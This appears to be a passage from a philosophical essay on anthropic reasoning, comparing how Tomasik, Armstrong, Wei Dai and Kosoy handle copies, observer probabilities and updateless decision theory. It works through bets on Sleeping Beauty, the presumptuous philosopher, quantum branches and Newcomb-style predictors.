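Tomasik devoted most of *Anthropics without Reference Classes* to comparing rules for working out which observer you are. In an ending he added in 2015, he wrote that most of this had been partly confused. He now thinks "you" can mean either the matter in one particular computer or the algorithm that several computers run. When you make a choice, the relevant "you" is the algorithm, because every computer that runs it carries out the choice. If the instances are identical, you don't need to divide probability among them. You start with the ordinary probability of each world and add up what all your instances would do there.

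This also gives Tomasik an answer to the philosopher John Searle, who pointed out that a computer simulation of a fire doesn't burn anything down and asked why a simulation of understanding should understand anything. Tomasik replies that one algorithm determines what both the real system and the simulated one do, so in making a choice you are real and simulated at once. He isn't claiming that the two systems are physically the same.

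Armstrong reaches the same sum without a view about what "you" means. He notes that anthropic decision theory can be written with different probability assignments, each updated in the usual way, and takes this to show that none of them is fundamental. He also thinks people usually argue about identity in the wrong direction. You can start with what you care about and work out a useful idea of identity from it, instead of first deciding who counts as yourself and then caring about that person.

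Armstrong's method has a practical advantage when the number of observers has no limit. One of Wei Dai's readers imagined an endless list of theories. The first has a trillion observers, the second a trillion trillion and so on, and the *n*th has probability 2<sup>−*n*</sup>. Under SIA, each theory gets half a trillion times the weight of the one before, so the weights have no finite total and can't be turned into probabilities. Armstrong's method multiplies 2<sup>−*n*</sup> by the value of what happens under each theory, and these products have a finite total as long as there is a limit to how good or bad an outcome can be.

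Tomasik leaves open a puzzle in which 100 computers run algorithm A, two run algorithm B, and neither algorithm can tell which it is. He asks whether you should give yourself even odds of being A or B and then act as if you are A, since you would have more influence if you were.

A bet shows what depends on this. Every computer can accept an offer that wins a charity £1 if the computer runs A and loses it £*L* if it runs B. If all 102 accept, the charity gains 100 − 2*L* pounds, so they should accept when *L* is below 50. With even odds, and counting everything your algorithm's instances do, you get the same limit:

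1/2 × 100 − 1/2 × 2*L*

If you gave yourself odds of 100 to 2 and still counted all the instances, you would accept a loss of up to £2,500. So even odds are right for this bet if both algorithms reason about it the same way. They work because the number of computers then enters the calculation only once, but nothing you have observed supports even odds when 100 of the 102 computers run A.

### Trading probability against concern

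In an early sketch of a decision theory for many universes, Wei Dai had noticed more generally that you can raise the probability that you are a particular copy and lower the value of what happens if you are that copy, without changing any expected value.

Take the two rooms in which copies differ in how simple they are to describe. You think you are in Room 1 with probability 4/5, and you value every penny equally. A bet wins 25p in Room 1 and loses 75p in Room 2. Somebody else gives each room 1/2 but counts each penny in Room 1 as 1.6 pence and each penny in Room 2 as 0.4:

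| | Room 1 | Room 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| You | 4/5 × 25p = 20p | 1/5 × −75p = −15p | +5p |
| The other person | 1/2 × 1.6 × 25p = 20p | 1/2 × 0.4 × −75p = −15p | +5p |

The entries match because 4/5 × 1 equals 1/2 × 1.6 and 1/5 × 1 equals 1/2 × 0.4. They would match for any other bet, so you and she will always make the same choices, even though one of you thinks she is probably in Room 1 and the other cares four times as much about what happens there as about the other room. Dai concluded that you can't discuss how likely you are to be a given copy without also discussing how much that copy's payoff should count.

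With Beauty's coupon, too, a halfer who cares twice as much about a pound on tails as on heads makes the same bets as a thirder who counts only her own coupon.

In *torture vs dust vs the presumptuous philosopher*, Dai applies this to an argument Bostrom used against SIA. Physicists have narrowed the possibilities to two theories, T1 and T2, which are equally likely on the evidence. T2 implies a trillion times as many observers as T1. The physicists are about to do a simple experiment to find out which is true, but a philosopher who accepts SIA tells them not to bother, because T2 is already a trillion times as likely.

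In Dai's example, the experiment costs $1. If the physicists skip it and assume T2, but T1 is true, they will build a power plant that explodes and kills somebody. An updateless agent keeps the probability of each theory at 1/2 and considers what a policy of skipping the experiment would do under both. Everyone in the agent's position follows the same policy, and there are a trillion times as many such people under T2. So for each person the policy kills if T1 is true, it saves a trillion people a dollar each if T2 is true.

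The choice now depends on whether enough small savings can outweigh a death. Dai compares this to Yudkowsky's question of whether to let one person be tortured to spare a vast number of people a speck of dust in the eye. If you think the savings outweigh the death, you skip the experiment and seem to believe SIA. If you think no amount of money makes up for a death, you do the experiment. In Dai's words, updateless decision theory "converts anthropic reasoning problems into ethical problems".

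He once argued from beliefs to values, proposing that people who take longer to describe should count for less. He has also argued from values to beliefs, suggesting that if there is no objective morality, the choice of starting probabilities may be more or less arbitrary. He wasn't sure which was right.

One reader argued that, given this link, anyone who accepts SIA and wants to maximize total value has to run a 50% risk of killing someone to save a dollar, which many people would find hard to accept. Others disliked the link. One thought morality should rest on what we know about the world, and another warned that a strong but harmful intuition about ethics could now spread to your beliefs. A third complained that updateless decision theory only passes the problem on to an unspecified "preference". Dai answered that we still learn something, because anyone with strong views about SIA now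 also has to accept certain views about value.

I think this answer is fair, but a belief can still mean something even when choices alone can't reveal it, as one of Armstrong's critics argued about Sleeping Beauty.

### Does the computation run anywhere?

All these calculations assume that we can count the copies or weigh them. Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment theory, thinks that in general we can't. She developed infra-Bayesianism, a decision theory for agents who can't settle on a single probability distribution. Such an agent keeps a set of distributions and chooses the policy that does best in the worst case.

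In *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), an interview on the AI safety research podcast AXRP, Kosoy starts with a program running on two servers in different rooms, which looks like two copies. She then imagines the servers side by side, and then a single computer that works out every byte twice in case a cosmic ray causes an error. At some point it becomes unclear whether there are still two copies, and she sees no general way to draw the line between one copy and two. She also doesn't see why giving a computer thicker wires should add copies.

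Kosoy asks only whether the universe runs your program with a given input. Suppose you will lift your left or right hand when you see a red room. If the physical world would look different depending on whether your program outputs "left" or "right", the universe runs your program with a red room as input. If it would look the same, you can't be sure that the program is running. The universe may run you with both a red room and a green one, and Kosoy is willing to call these two copies. But she thinks there is no fact about how many copies see the same red room after the same history.

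This changes some of the answers. If Beauty's coupons pay for pleasant experiences that are exactly alike at both wakings, the second experience adds nothing, so she weighs a loss of *x* on heads against a single gain of 1 − *x* on tails and pays up to 50p. If the money goes to a charity instead, the second payment helps more people, so she can still pay up to 67p. In Yudkowsky's lottery, a trillion identical copies who enjoy the news for ten seconds count no more than one such copy.

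A serious difficulty for this view is Bostrom's argument that hurting someone must add to the pain in the world, even if an identical brain already feels that pain elsewhere. Kosoy has a partial answer for quantum branches. In preliminary work, she thinks she can show that her theory gives the usual quantum predictions with a single result for each measurement, as if the universe ran as few computations as possible. This would remove most of the extra branches, but not the copies on distant planets in a very large universe.

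The theory also implies that an agent of this kind can never prefer that a program not run, which Kosoy calls the theory's weirdest and most controversial part. However closely the agent examines the world, a finer description might reveal further programs, so she can never rule out that a given program is running. Since she prepares for the worst case, she has to assume that a program she dislikes is running no matter what she does. An agent who wanted to prevent somebody's suffering would have to express this wish in some other way.

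### What you will see

Some questions about copying seem to have answers that don't depend on what anyone wants. Suppose scientists copy you in each of a hundred rounds and tell each resulting person whether she is the original. You will remember being the original in some proportion of the rounds, and it seems you could ask what proportion to expect even if you didn't care about any of the copies.

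Someone who shares Dai's view can reply that an outsider could describe the experiment completely by listing every copy and what each one remembers. Between them, the copies would remember nearly every possible sequence, and there may be no further fact about which sequence "you" will see.

Dai also gives an example in which remembered frequencies are a bad guide to betting. In each round, scientists make two copies of a man, and each of the three guesses whether he is the original. The scientists then tell them the answer, copy each man who guessed correctly, and give the new copy a cake. At the end of the round, they delete everyone except the original. After many rounds, the survivor remembers having been the original every time. But always guessing "original" earns one cake per round, while always guessing "not the original" earns two.

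A critic can object that the scientists have destroyed most of the evidence. If we include everyone who learned the answer, only a third were originals, which matches the better bet. That lets us keep the idea of a correct frequency in this example, but only if we count each copy once. If the copies ran on computers of different sizes, we would need to know whether size mattered before we could work out the frequency.

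Quantum measurements are a harder case for people who want to replace probabilities with concern. Physicists who measure ten of our electrons usually find that about nine are up, and they would surely find this whatever they cared about. Tomasik thinks that you are in both branches, and that the weight of 0.9 means your actions matter nine times as much in the up branch as in the other, not that you are 90% likely to find yourself there. But physicists came to believe in these weights by counting results. If a weight only measures how much to care, it is unclear why past counts should be evidence for it.

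Tomasik would reply that you should act as if your observations are typical, because you can do more good in the worlds where they are. Earlier in the same essay, he admits that it is unsettling to accept a scientific result only because it is a good gamble. I share this worry, because the measurement also seems to be evidence that the result is true.

### What follows from a policy

The policy rule needs a function that gives the outcome in each world under each policy. This function is easy to specify for the coupon, but for the distant duplicates, the whole disagreement is about what the function should be. Someone who agrees with Lewis could define it with the other duplicate's choice held fixed, and the rule would then favor keeping the $1,000.

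Planning earlier doesn't always help. Cooper and colleagues imagine a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor bases its prediction on your DNA at birth. A causal decision theorist who plans at any time after she is born will still plan to take both boxes, because her plan can't change her DNA. They therefore define the best policy evidentially, by what you should expect given that you follow it. That is a substantial assumption, and someone who rejects it will fill in the right-hand column of the table differently.

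Kosoy and Appel, in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, find that an updateless agent takes responsibility for too much. Her responsibility covers everything her program does on a given input, even when somebody runs it with false memories. If she has to allow for this, she can never be sure that anything she remembers happened, so she can't learn from experience. They therefore make her responsible for her response to a history only if the universe also runs her at every earlier stage of that history and her remembered actions are ones she would really have taken.

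Sleep doesn't break such a history, because the history depends on the sequence of observations and actions, not on an unbroken physical process. But if a brain forms by chance with memories of a life that nobody lived, its choices are outside her control. If somebody did live that life, the brain and the person have the same history, so the restriction doesn't distinguish between them. So although Kosoy and Appel don't count copies, they still need a rule about which instances of a program a policy controls.

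Defenders of the policy rule can reply that this is an easier question than the one about credit. They need to know what changes when the policy changes, but not how to divide the result or how likely you are to be each copy. Kosoy's test also allows for degrees. She told AXRP that if the physical outcomes for two possible outputs of a program partly overlap, the size of the overlap determines how likely the universe is to be running the program.

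For example, if you take one box, the predictor who is right 75% of the time fills the closed box with probability 3/4 and leaves it empty with probability 1/4. If you take both, the probabilities are reversed. The two distributions share 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2 of their probability, so, judging by the box alone, there is at least a 1/2 chance that the universe runs your program there. The slope of this predictor's dependence function is also 1/2.

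The test gives a number without counting anybody, but it starts from a hypothesis about how the box's contents would differ if your program gave a different output. Lewis would say that they wouldn't differ, because the predictor has already filled the box or left it empty. To use the test against him, Kosoy would first have to persuade him that a computation's result can vary while the past stays fixed, or that the past can vary with it.
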